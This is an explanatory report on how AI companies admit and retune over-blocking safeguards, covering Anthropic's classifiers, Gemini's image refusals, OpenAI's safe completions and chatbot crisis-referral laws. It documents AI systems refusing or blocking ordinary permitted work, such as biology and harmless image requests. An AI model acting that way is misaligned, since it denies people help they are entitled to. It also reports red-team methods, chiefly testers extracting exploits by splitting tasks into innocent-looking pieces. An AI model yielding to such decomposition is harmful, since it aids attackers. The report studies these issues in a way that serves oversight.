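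This is a real advantage of secrecy, and Mowshowitz believed it was Anthropic's actual reason. He gave the company an A+ for reversing so quickly without first defending the policy. He gave its explanation only a B- because he wanted it to take more responsibility for how the mistake happened. Lambert also welcomed the change but said it did not fully restore trust.

Anthropic warned in a statement to Goldman that the reversal might mean more false positives for users while it refined the classifiers. Researchers would now know when the filter had caught them, though this might happen more often.

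Anthropic kept the restriction and gave a further reason for it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that the company wanted to stop foreign adversaries from using Claude to improve their chips. Anthropic's later rules are consistent with this national-security argument, though it could look like an afterthought because the original passage had referred to other AI developers in general. By autumn, Anthropic listed low-level programming for "certain non-standard chips" among the tasks that Fable 5 might hand over to Opus.

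It is hard to find out whether the visible filter did block more harmless work. Anthropic rewrote the passage on 11 June and noted the change at the front of the system card, but it removed the 0.03% estimate without replacing it. Anthropic concedes in its developer documentation that harmless machine-learning work can trigger the filter. As of September, it listed the filter there among those with "low volumes of false positives", while on its help page for users it describes their false positive rates as the lowest. The filter could produce few false positives and still have a high false positive rate, because few people do this kind of work.

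### An explanation after withdrawal

In early February 2024, Google gave its Gemini chatbot a feature that could generate images of people. Within three weeks, users were sharing pictures of Black Vikings and Black Nazi soldiers and complaining that Gemini seemed to refuse to draw white people, according to Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024). Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* reported that Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people on a Thursday and published its explanation the next day.

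In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan (2024) described two faults. Google had tuned Gemini's image generator to show a range of people, because someone who asks for a picture of football players may not want them all to have the same ethnicity. The tuning did not exclude requests where a range made no sense, such as those about a particular historical setting. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Raghavan said that users who asked for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get exactly that.

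The most useful part of the explanation was its separation of the two faults, because they need different repairs. Teaching the model to respect historical settings wouldn't necessarily stop it from refusing ordinary requests. Raghavan didn't explain how both faults got through testing before launch or say how many people they affected. He promised extensive testing before the feature came back but gave no date, and he warned that Gemini would still make mistakes.

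A few days later Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he hoped to have the feature back within weeks. Google began restoring it only at the end of August, starting with paying users. For those six months, the withdrawal also harmed people who wanted an ordinary picture of a teacher or a family, because they couldn't get one from Gemini.

### What a useful admission contains

An admission is most useful when it lets outsiders judge the rule and check later whether the company has fixed it. To do that, they need to know which legitimate users were affected, how many people or requests were involved, why it happened, what will change and by when, and how the change will affect the amount of harm the rule fails to catch.

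| | Fable 5 launch warning | Reversal on AI development | Gemini explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who was affected | Yes, by subject | Yes, by type of work | Partly: types of request only |
| How many | Partly: under 5% of sessions, harmful or not | Partly: 0.03% of traffic, for the old filter only | No |
| Why | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What changes | Partly: narrower filters, no details | Yes: a visible fallback | Partly: improvements and testing |
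| By when | No date for narrower filters | Yes: that week | No |
| What happens to missed harm | Partly: tests of the strict filters only | Partly: a reason for concern, no estimate | No |

Anthropic's reversal is the best of these admissions, partly because it was the simplest to describe. Anthropic could name a specific change and a week for making it, whereas Google was still working out how to repair its model. The reversal also ranks well because Anthropic had published a traffic estimate in the original system card, before anyone complained.

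All three admissions explain why the problem arose, but none fully covers the numbers or missed harm. Reasons are easy to give and hard for outsiders to disprove. Publishing numbers is riskier for a company because people can hold it to them later. If Anthropic had predicted that the visible filter would affect 0.1% of traffic, a later figure of 0.5% would have been embarrassing.

Raghavan said Google had tuned the feature partly to avoid violent and sexually explicit images and depictions of real people. Making the model less cautious could have weakened those protections, and he didn't say how Google would prevent that.

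### Correction or damage control

These admissions can be taken as evidence that correction works. Anthropic changed an unpopular rule in a day and still promises visible fallbacks in its current documentation. It also introduced a narrower biology filter after its launch warning. A company that only wanted to stop the complaints could have apologised and done much less.

A more sceptical reading is that admitting a mistake is the easiest response to bad publicity. The hidden restriction affected a tiny share of traffic, but it angered AI researchers with large audiences about a week after Anthropic filed confidentially to go public. Biologists had most of their requests blocked, yet they waited two months. Anthropic also kept the restriction and gave up only the secrecy, which had caused the most outrage.

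The difference in speed also has a technical explanation. Anthropic already had a visible fallback for other subjects and could extend it to AI development, but narrowing the biology filter required building a better classifier. The timing is therefore only slight evidence for the sceptical reading. Both readings could be partly right, since bad publicity may make a company correct its mistakes.

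A company's behavior after public attention fades is better evidence of its motives. A company committed to correction is likely to fix errors even when the people affected have no audience, and to publish figures even when they are unflattering. Anthropic, for example, could report whether wrongful blocks of machine-learning work rose after June, as it had warned they might. A company that mainly wants to avoid bad publicity is likely to correct more errors when more people complain, and to make vaguer promises as the complaints die down.

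Another test is whether Anthropic keeps disclosing unpopular safeguards. Researchers learned about the hidden restriction only because the company had described it in the system card, so the outcry punished Anthropic for disclosing the policy as well as for adopting it. Mowshowitz argued that every AI company already inhibits some answers in ways users can't see. A company that cared only about its reputation might conclude that it should have left the description out. Users would have trouble noticing an undisclosed restriction, because a weakened answer looks much like an ordinary mistake. An outside auditor with access to the safeguards could check for one.

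## How a safeguard is retuned or redesigned

After a company admits that a filter blocks too much, it has to decide what to change. It can raise the threshold for blocking, make the filter better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones, permit something it used to forbid, or make the consequences of a block milder for the user. Companies often report the combined effect of several of these changes as a single percentage, which makes it hard to tell whether the filter itself has improved.

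### Four kinds of correction

A classifier gives each request a score, and the system blocks everything above a threshold. Raising the threshold is the simplest change because it needs no retraining. It lets through more harmless requests, but also more harmful ones.

To make the classifier more accurate, the company retrains it until harmless and harmful requests get clearly different scores. The company can then block fewer harmless requests without missing more harmful ones.

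Narrowing the rule means deciding to allow an activity it used to prohibit. The classifier may be no better at recognising anything, but blocking that activity now counts as a mistake.

The company can also leave the filter alone and soften the consequence, for example by sending a flagged request to a weaker model instead of refusing it.

Suppose a biology filter receives 100 harmful requests, 1,000 requests for help with dual-use research and 10,000 everyday questions. The numbers are invented.

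| | Harmful requests blocked | Research requests blocked | Everyday questions blocked | Total blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original filter | 99 | 950 | 3,000 | 4,049 |
| Higher threshold | 95 | 800 | 1,000 | 1,895 |
| More accurate classifier | 99 | 950 | 1,000 | 2,049 |
| Narrower rule that allows research | 99 | 100 | 3,000 | 3,199 |
| Softer consequence | 99 | 950 | 3,000 | 4,049 |

The higher threshold cuts total blocks the most, by 53% compared with 49% for the more accurate classifier, but it misses five harmful requests instead of one. The softer consequence doesn't reduce the number of blocks, though users may prefer it to a modest reduction.

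To tell these corrections apart, an outsider would need to know how often the filter blocks harmless requests, how often it catches harmful ones, and what the rule covers, before and after the change.

### Anthropic's biology filter, June to August 2026

Fable 5 launched on 9 June with a classifier that blocked nearly all biology. To fix this, Anthropic first revised what it calls the classifier's constitution, the text that tells the classifier what to block. This is separate from the constitution that shapes Claude's values. Over several weeks, staff rewrote the rules and described harmless uses in detail so that the classifier would learn to allow them. They also asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the changes.

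Staff then used the new rules to produce training data, retrained the classifier on that data, and checked that it would "still generally trigger" on harmful content and dual-use research. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, the new version reached the company's own apps and developer platform on 6 August, 58 days after launch. Customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services got it later.

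Users had noticed the old filter. The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe'* describes sessions that stopped mid-task and quotes an observer's joke that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made". The August version let through more everyday questions and more clinical questions from doctors and nurses.

Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked. In these fields, harmless and harmful work can involve the same steps. To make a live vaccine, for example, scientists have to grow the pathogen it is meant to protect against.

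The update seems to have combined several kinds of correction. Anthropic's diagram of it shows the classifier's boundary moving towards the harmful end, as it would after a simple change of threshold. The company also said the classifier now distinguished harmless questions from dual-use ones better, which is a gain in accuracy.

It is less clear whether Anthropic narrowed the rule. In the diagram, the everyday questions fall in the safety margin. On that account, the filter blocked them only as a precaution, and the rule's target hardly changed. But Anthropic also said it had intentionally launched Fable 5 "with almost all biology queries blocked", which sounds more like a broad rule that it later narrowed.

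Being blocked also had milder consequences by August. Flagged biology questions had gone to Opus 4.8 in June but now went to Opus 5, so a virologist whose questions the filter still blocked got answers from a newer model. The 85% figure doesn't include this improvement.

Anthropic has described that figure in two ways. In August it said that biology fallbacks had fallen by about 85% across its products. In its September announcement of Fable 5.1, it said that the safeguards fired 85% less often on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Suppose there were originally 1,000 biology fallbacks, 700 on elementary questions and 300 on research questions. By the August description, 150 would remain. By the September description, 105 of the elementary ones would remain, and if the research ones were unchanged, total biology fallbacks would have fallen by about 60%.

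The effect also varied by product. According to the website Noqta, fallbacks on all subjects fell by 67% on Claude.ai, 55% in Cowork (Anthropic's tool for office work) and 17% in Claude Code. These figures are second-hand but plausible. If biology fallbacks fell by 85% on each product and nothing else changed, biology had caused nearly four-fifths of all fallbacks on Claude.ai but only a fifth in Claude Code, where many programmers would hardly have noticed the update.

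The most important figure Anthropic left out is the change in the share of harmful requests the classifier misses. "Still generally trigger" could describe a classifier that catches 99% of harmful requests or one that catches 90%, so outsiders can't tell whether the update was closer to the second or third row of the invented table. Anthropic could have said whether the old and new classifiers caught the same share of a fixed set of harmful requests. It published something close to that for cybersecurity a month later.

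### The cybersecurity filter in Fable 5.1

In July, Anthropic published the rules for Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier. The rules divided security work into four categories, from prohibited to benign. Searches for software vulnerabilities fell into two of these categories because Anthropic mainly wanted to block searches that other widely available models couldn't do as well.

That rule must have been hard to apply, because nobody knows how difficult a vulnerability is to find until someone finds it. The rule's cutoff would also move whenever another company released a better model. According to SC Media, Anthropic predicted at Fable 5's launch that rivals could release equally capable models with fewer protections within six to twelve months.

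Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, has a different rule. Users may ask it to look for vulnerabilities in the source code that programmers write, but not in the compiled binaries that computers run. Defenders usually have their own programs' source code, while attackers often have only the binary. The new rule is looser and probably easier to apply, since a classifier can detect which kind of file the user has supplied. Penetration testing and writing exploits remained blocked.

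Anthropic expected about 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code, but elsewhere in the same announcement it called the 60% a reduction in false positives, due partly to the new permission to find vulnerabilities. Press coverage, such as ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’*, repeated the second description.

But fewer interventions do not necessarily mean fewer false positives. Blocking a search for a difficult vulnerability was correct under the July rules, so permitting that search removed a correct block.

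Suppose the old filter made 100 blocks, 40 of them on vulnerability searches that Anthropic now allows. Permitting those searches leaves 60 blocks, which have to fall to 40 to reach the announced reduction. The classifier therefore needs to improve only enough to eliminate a third of the remaining blocks. If the newly permitted searches had accounted for 60 of the original blocks, the classifier wouldn't have needed to improve at all.

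After the export controls, Anthropic added a classifier that flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, so some of the 60% may only have reversed that increase.

The Fable 5.1 system card has better evidence of accuracy. Anthropic sampled cybersecurity traffic from two older models and had an AI grader pick out the purely defensive sessions, such as fixing known vulnerabilities or responding to a break-in. The rules already allowed this work, so the new permission can't explain a lower block rate. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less of it than Fable 5, though still more than Opus 5.

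A higher threshold could have produced the same result, so the tests on harmful requests also matter. Fable 5.1's classifiers got a perfect score on Anthropic's set of harmful examples. That score can't rule out a small loss of protection, but Fable 5.1 also held up about as well as Fable 5 against Anthropic's automated attacker.

Outside testers also found few weaknesses. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to get working exploits for known vulnerabilities, and never got a complete one from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, its testers succeeded by splitting the job into innocent-looking pieces and using a weaker model for the critical steps. Another firm, Gray Swan, ran an automated attacker on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions and got useful information on only two, both dual-use.

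Taken together, these results suggest that the classifier did become more accurate, by an unknown amount that is probably less than 60%.

Narrowing the rule also changed what counted as a failure. Gray Swan's attacker got Fable 5.1 to identify vulnerabilities and sometimes to write inputs that demonstrated them. Anthropic didn't count this as a breach because its policy now permits it. In June, a report of similar behaviour had led to the export controls. A looser rule can therefore reduce recorded false negatives as well as false positives, even if the classifier doesn't change.

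The system card is more complete on the model's own refusals, which Anthropic tested without the classifiers. It reports both kinds of error together.

| | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests handled safely |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 on Claude.ai | 0.59% | 99.54% |
| Fable 5.1 on Claude.ai | 0.34% | 99.53% |
| Fable 5, no system prompt | 0.01% | 96.94% |
| Fable 5.1, no system prompt | 0% | 94.67% |

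On Claude.ai, over-refusal fell with no measurable loss of safety. Without the system prompt, the app's standing instructions to the model, over-refusal was already almost absent, and the model handled harmful requests somewhat worse. Anthropic says most of the difference from Opus 5 on this test came from questions about illegal drugs, and that it grades such answers strictly.

Anthropic worked on the classifiers because Fable 5 itself hardly ever refused harmless requests in these tests. Retraining the main model would therefore have done little to help biologists whose requests were blocked.

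### Both filters in Fable 5.2

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version on 9 November. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 produced about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early tests on Claude.ai, Claude Code and Cowork. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

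Fable 5.1 had kept the August biology filter, so the reductions can be roughly combined. Of every 100 biology fallbacks at launch, about 15 would have remained after August and nine after November. For cybersecurity, 100 interventions before Fable 5.1 would have fallen to 40 in September and 16 in November. These are loose estimates, because the September cybersecurity figure covers only Claude Code and the biology estimate depends on which description of the 85% is right.

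Verified access can also lower the count, because a penetration tester who switches to Mythos stops setting off Fable's filter.

The November figures, like the earlier ones, count all blocks, both correct and mistaken. The filter still stops penetration testing, exploit writing and most biology research. The fall from 100 biology fallbacks to nine may have made almost no difference to a professional virologist.

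Anthropic has softened the consequence of a block for biology but not for cybersecurity. Flagged biology requests go to Opus 5, while flagged cybersecurity requests still go to the older Opus 4.8. A stronger fallback model would be more useful to blocked security professionals, but also to attackers. In one of Anthropic's tests on the Firefox browser, Opus 5 produced 131 working exploits in 250 attempts. The risk of helping attackers may be why Anthropic kept the older model for cybersecurity, though Opus 5 has safeguards of its own.

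### OpenAI's safe completions

Anthropic kept its basic design and improved the classifiers. OpenAI had made a more fundamental change when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. It had previously trained its models to judge the request and either answer fully or refuse. With GPT-5 it introduced "safe completions", which restrict what the answer may contain.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with two requests for the same technical details about setting off a firework compound from a distance. OpenAI's earlier model o3 fully answered the request that reads like an engineering exercise, but refused the one phrased more suspiciously. The old training was too strict or too lenient depending on how a question was phrased.

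OpenAI therefore rewrote its policy on illegal activity so that the test is whether an answer would make harm materially easier. The model can now answer a question about how car thieves work with a broad overview of well-known methods, but not with instructions. If the user states an intention to do harm, it should still refuse to give even general information.

In the first of two training stages, the researchers give a reasoning model a prompt along with the relevant safety rules and record how it reasons and answers. They discard unsafe answers and train the new model on the rest, leaving the rules out of the prompt. The new model learns to choose among a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal with a reason and suggested alternatives.

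In the second stage, the model practises on further prompts and receives a reward for each answer. One grader scores the answer's safety, s, from 0 to 1, and another scores its helpfulness, h, on the same scale. The reward is

r = h × s.

A dangerous answer with s = 0 gets no reward, however helpful it is. A bare refusal is perfectly safe but might score only 0.1 for helpfulness, so it gets a reward of 0.1. A general answer with h = 0.6 and s = 1 gets 0.6, more than a detailed borderline answer with h = 0.9 and s = 0.5, which gets 0.45. This trains the model to give as much help as it safely can. Indirect help, such as suggesting a good alternative, also counts.

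Yuan and colleagues, all at OpenAI, tested the method in two ways. They trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training, and they compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. The main test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, and an AI model graded four answers to each.

In the controlled pair, safe-completion training made answers to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same on harmless and malicious ones. Helpfulness, on a scale from 1 to 4, rose slightly for harmless and dual-use prompts and by more than a point for malicious ones. GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. However, those two models differ in many other ways, so these gains can't be attributed to the training alone.

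Human reviewers also compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity, without seeing OpenAI's policy. Ties account for the missing share in the last two columns.

| | Safe answers, refusal training | Safe answers, safe completions | Refusal training more helpful | Safe completions more helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair | 87% | 90% | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | 85% | 90% | 32% | 56% |

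A separate test used 620 prompts related to biological weapons, including some harmless ones. In the controlled pair, safety stayed level while helpfulness rose by about half a point. GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers were also less serious than o3's, with 14.7% carrying a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% for o3.

The helpfulness scores partly favour the new method by design. The grading scale gives a bare refusal 1 point, general safety advice 2 and concrete alternatives 3, and the training rewards the model for offering such advice and alternatives. The large gain on malicious prompts may therefore mostly reflect more informative refusals. The gain on harmless prompts matters more to people whose harmless requests a model used to refuse, and it was small in the controlled test. The human reviews are stronger evidence because the reviewers used their own judgement.

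Some legitimate users also get less help than before. A fireworks engineer who asked o3 the neutrally worded question got the numbers. GPT-5 withheld them, pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered a circuit template with no values filled in. Withholding the numbers may be right if they are dangerous, but it shows that OpenAI tightened its rules in some places while loosening them in others.

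OpenAI's safe completions and Anthropic's fallbacks are both compromises between answering and refusing. With a fallback, a weaker model tries to answer the whole question, so an attacker gets only the help that model can give. With a safe completion, the stronger model answers but leaves out the dangerous part, so the protection depends on how well it was trained to recognise that part. Neither gives a vetted professional the best model's full answer, so both companies also need verified access for these users.

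Partial answers also make later progress harder to measure. When Pattison and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 in 2026, they counted answers that offered only sympathy or legal alternatives as refusals. OpenAI encouraged such answers if it trained GPT-5.4 with the same reward. By encouraging them, a company can reduce its refusal rate even if many users still don't get what they asked for.

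## Chatbot rules for users in distress

In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sued OpenAI because he had discussed suicide with ChatGPT. OpenAI made ChatGPT more restrictive, and by October the company was promising to undo much of the change. Rules for users in distress are harder to set than a weapons filter because a badly handled refusal can hurt the person the rule is meant to protect.

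### OpenAI's restrictions and their partial reversal

Other families sued too. In February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* reported that a court had combined mental health cases about ChatGPT into one California proceeding, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more. OpenAI asked people to reserve judgement until the facts came out in court. The lawsuits show that the danger is serious, but we can't tell from them how often ChatGPT has contributed to a death.

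OpenAI had already admitted that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations, according to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman*. After the August lawsuit, OpenAI toned down ChatGPT's personality and moved some users to a version meant for younger people, and in September it added parental controls. Users complained that ChatGPT had been "lobotomized" and gave worse answers. The restrictions may not explain all of these complaints, because GPT-5 had come out that summer and some users already missed the warmer model it replaced.

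Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* reported that on 14 October Altman acknowledged the restrictions had made ChatGPT "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems". He said OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health issues and could safely relax the rules in most cases. ChatGPT would get more personality within weeks, and verified adults could generate erotica from around December. He gave no test results to show that relaxing the rules was safe.

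OpenAI estimated the same month that 0.15% of its weekly users showed explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) cites this figure. With about 800 million weekly users, that would be 1.2 million people. Most of them may have come to no harm from ChatGPT, but even a small mistake in the rule could affect thousands.

OpenAI has kept only some of Altman's promises. It released GPT-5.1 in November 2025 with a warmer tone and more personality settings. The "adult mode" missed its December date, and in March 2026 OpenAI reportedly postponed it indefinitely. In September, the Brazilian newspaper article *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (A Crítica, 2026) reported that the mode had no launch date and that the limits on erotic content still applied.

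In August 2026, OpenAI began moving every user it could identify as under 18 to ChatGPT for Teens, which uses no romantic language, doesn't imply that it has feelings, and has tighter limits on subjects such as self-harm and eating disorders (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens*). Parents who have linked their accounts get alerts in a few high-risk situations.

The commentary *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (Elgan, 2026) calls the teen version an admission that OpenAI can switch off harmful features and chooses to leave them on for adults. A year earlier, Altman had defended the looser rules on the principle that OpenAI should "treat adult users like adults". Both could be partly right. A chatbot that acts like a friend may be bad for a 14-year-old and welcome to most 40-year-olds, in which case separate rules for teens and adults are better than one rule for everyone. But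 age is a crude guide to who is vulnerable, so an adult in crisis still gets the looser rules.

The teen version may also be too weak. Bonifacic reported that Common Sense Media, a child safety group, tested it and found that it failed in five key areas (*Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, 2026). Dupré reported that some of the promised protections didn't work in the same tests (*OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, 2026).

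### How a refusal or a hotline number can do harm

Suppose somebody has spent an hour telling a chatbot about a trauma. They mention hurting themselves, and the chatbot replies that it can't continue and gives a hotline number. Ni and Yang called the damage this might do "abrupt refusal secondary harm" in *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (December 2025). They argued that the person has come to trust the chatbot, so a sudden cutoff feels like rejection, and the shame may keep them from asking anyone else for help. They compared the cutoff to a therapist dropping a patient without warning, which professional ethics forbids.

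Ni and Yang's paper is a conceptual argument, illustrated mainly by one anonymised social media post from a user interrupted by a safety warning. They also propose a gentler procedure, in which the chatbot explains its limits early, acknowledges the person's feelings, takes responsibility for the restriction and offers at least two safe options. They acknowledge that they haven't tested it.

In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals about such refusals, then interviewed 16 of them. Respondents rated the psychological effect of refusals from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). Users gave an average of 3.64 and professionals 4.07, both close to the midpoint of 4. The difference between the groups could easily be chance, because the groups were small and individual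 ratings varied widely.

Those averages do little to support the idea that refusals usually do serious harm, especially since the researchers took their examples from news stories and Reddit posts, which lean towards bad experiences. But an average near the middle can also occur when refusals help some people and hurt others. Respondents were also mostly judging refusals that other people had received, because only 13 of the 32 users had experienced one while seeking support.

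The interviews show why the same referral can affect people differently. One man was angry and sad when ChatGPT told him to get help, and said he felt he was losing a friend. He later decided the advice was right, and noted that he lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre. A disabled woman felt unable to use the standard referral, the US crisis line 988, because she was afraid it might trace her location or send the police.

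The professionals generally still wanted chatbots to refer people to human care, because nobody can predict how someone in crisis will take an improvised answer. One said that giving only a crisis number could feel like "the AI is hanging up on them".

Ajmani and colleagues heard from 53 people who had used a chatbot during a mental health crisis. Many had turned to it because they couldn't get professional help or didn't want to burden anyone. The 16 experts in the study considered human connection essential in a crisis, so the researchers concluded that a chatbot should help people get ready to contact someone. They also cited earlier research which found that crisis lines reduce callers' immediate risk, but that few people call when a website only shows them the number.

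The survey took place in May and June 2025, before OpenAI tightened its rules, so it can't show the effects of that change. Neither study can show whether a script helps or harms, because neither randomly assigned people different replies and tracked what they did next.

### What chatbots do when someone declines a referral

The largest test so far measured the chatbots' behaviour instead of the users'. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. A simulated user mentioned suicidal thoughts, turned down each suggestion of outside help with a line such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you", and finally changed the subject to medieval history.

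Every chatbot suggested outside help in every conversation, and in 99.7% of conversations it did so in its first reply. The chatbots differed widely in how long they kept recommending help after the user refused it. On average, Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through 9.94 of ten refusals, and Claude Opus 5.5 through 0.01. The table shows five of the chatbots.

| | Conversations still recommending help after ten refusals | Replies to refusals that asked about safety | Replies to refusals that offered to keep talking |
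|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.3% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.7% | 97.4% | 96.8% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 26.0% | 97.0% | 97.7% |
| ChatGPT's default model | 0% | 98.4% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash came closest to the repeated script that users in the interviews disliked. It rarely asked whether the person was safe or offered to keep talking. Claude Opus 5.5 did both every time but almost never mentioned outside help again until the user changed the subject. Chatbots that stopped recommending help sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support, which could deepen the reliance that worries clinicians.

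Only 2% of the replies that urged people to get help included a question about what was stopping them. That question is standard in training for non-clinicians who may meet someone at risk. It would also have suited the woman who was afraid of the crisis line, since her answer could have guided the chatbot in looking for another kind of help.

In all five pairs of models that the researchers compared, the newer model stopped recommending help after fewer user refusals. In OpenAI's two pairs, the number fell by about half. This could reflect the relaxation that Altman promised, but Nepal and colleagues couldn't determine the cause, and they tested the models without the extra instructions and safeguards that ChatGPT itself may have. Nobody yet knows how many times a chatbot should repeat a referral, so the newer models may be better or worse for users.

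### What California and New York require

California and New York were putting chatbot rules into law while OpenAI was loosening its own. California's governor signed SB 243 the day before Altman's announcement, and New York's law took effect three weeks later. Both laws cover chatbots that can keep up a relationship with a user.

California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), the text of SB 243, allows a company to offer a companion chatbot only if it maintains a protocol to keep the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content. The protocol must include a referral to a crisis service when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, and the company must publish the protocol's details. New York State's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* requires a similar referral and reasonable efforts to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts. The next section of the law, New York State Senate's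 *Notifications* (2025), covers reminders that the user isn't talking to a human.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Took effect | January 2026 | 5 November 2025 |
| Notice that the chatbot isn't human | Known minors, and anyone if a reasonable person would be misled | All users when they start, at most once a day |
| Repeated reminder | Known minors, at least every three hours, with advice to take a break | All users, at least every three hours of continued use |
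| Crisis referral | Any user who expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Any user who expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm |
| Enforcement | Injured users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day |

Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* is the source for the New York penalties and reports that the money goes to a suicide prevention fund.

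Neither law requires a chatbot to end the conversation, so a company could comply by having its chatbot give the crisis number, ask what makes it hard to call, and keep talking. Tang and colleagues worry that companies will instead choose standard wording because it is easier to defend legally. This is plausible, since a missing referral is a clear violation that a lawyer can find in a transcript, while a cold and useless referral satisfies the law. The September results fit this pattern, as all 17 chatbots gave the referral and differed only in what they did afterwards. But they may well have behaved the same way without the laws.

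California's lawmakers narrowed the reminder requirement before passing it. An early draft required a reminder every three hours for all users, according to a California State Senate analysis. A later draft required it only for chatbots that could mislead a reasonable person into thinking they were human, according to a California Legislature analysis. The final law requires it only for users known to be minors. An isolated adult who knows the chatbot is a machine may therefore get no reminder in California but several during a long evening of use in New York.

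### Whether the reminders help

New York's reason for the reminders was that people can become attached to a chatbot even when they know what it is. State lawmaker Alex Bores told Gothamist that people start to react to a chatbot as if it were human, and that a reminder "interrupts that process" (*NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*). Governor Kathy Hochul's announcement also described the rule as a way to interrupt extended use (*Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions*, Flack Broadcasting). A 2025 opinion piece in Undark argued that a single notice isn't enough and called for frequent reminders during emotional conversations.

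Some evidence suggests that companion chatbots can be bad for people. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 12,000 French adults, which found that four weeks of chatbot conversations may leave people lonelier. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reported lower well-being among people with few social ties who sought emotional support from AI companions. This could be partly because unhappy people seek more support. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) found no overall effect on loneliness after 21 days, but with 183 participants it could have missed a small effect.

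None of this shows that a reminder would help. In a February 2026 opinion paper, summarised in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argued that reminders might harm users. They pointed to studies in which people became strongly attached to chatbots while knowing that the chatbots weren't human. Some people confide in a chatbot precisely because a machine won't judge them or gossip. Telling a lonely person that their only source of support isn't real could make them feel more alone, and the researchers fear that in extreme cases it could contribute to suicidal thoughts.

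Two experiments support the claim that reminders do little. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. The chatbot moved their views by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent AI label. The two shifts were equivalent by the study's preset test. The label added almost no information, because 98% to 99% of every group already knew they were talking to an AI. Disclosing that the chatbot was designed to persuade them, along with its instructions, cut the shift to 6.3 points.

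In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw a banner saying "This chatbot is AI, not human", which had no detectable effect on any measure, including how understood and cared for they felt. A stronger warning, that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, made people trust it less but didn't make them more willing to repair the conflict.

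These results are also weak evidence against the claim that reminders hurt users, because the labels didn't make people feel noticeably worse about the chatbot. But the participants were ordinary adults having one short conversation. Almost none of them would have depended on that chatbot for company, so the experiments can't show what happens to the isolated users whom Laestadius and Campos-Castillo worry about.

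The experiments don't refute Bores either. He accepted that users know they are talking to a machine, but argued that the interruption itself weakens the attachment. A banner that stays on the screen from the start doesn't interrupt the user, so it doesn't test this claim. A fair test would follow regular users of companion chatbots for several weeks and compare a "not human" reminder, a plain suggestion to take a break, and no message. If the suggestion worked as well as the reminder, the state could keep the interruption and drop the wording that might hurt users.

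The two states' laws could allow a cheaper comparison, because many adults in New York should see reminders that similar adults in California don't. The comparison would fail if companies show the same messages everywhere for simplicity. People in the two states also differ in other ways, which could distort the results.

### Which error is better measured

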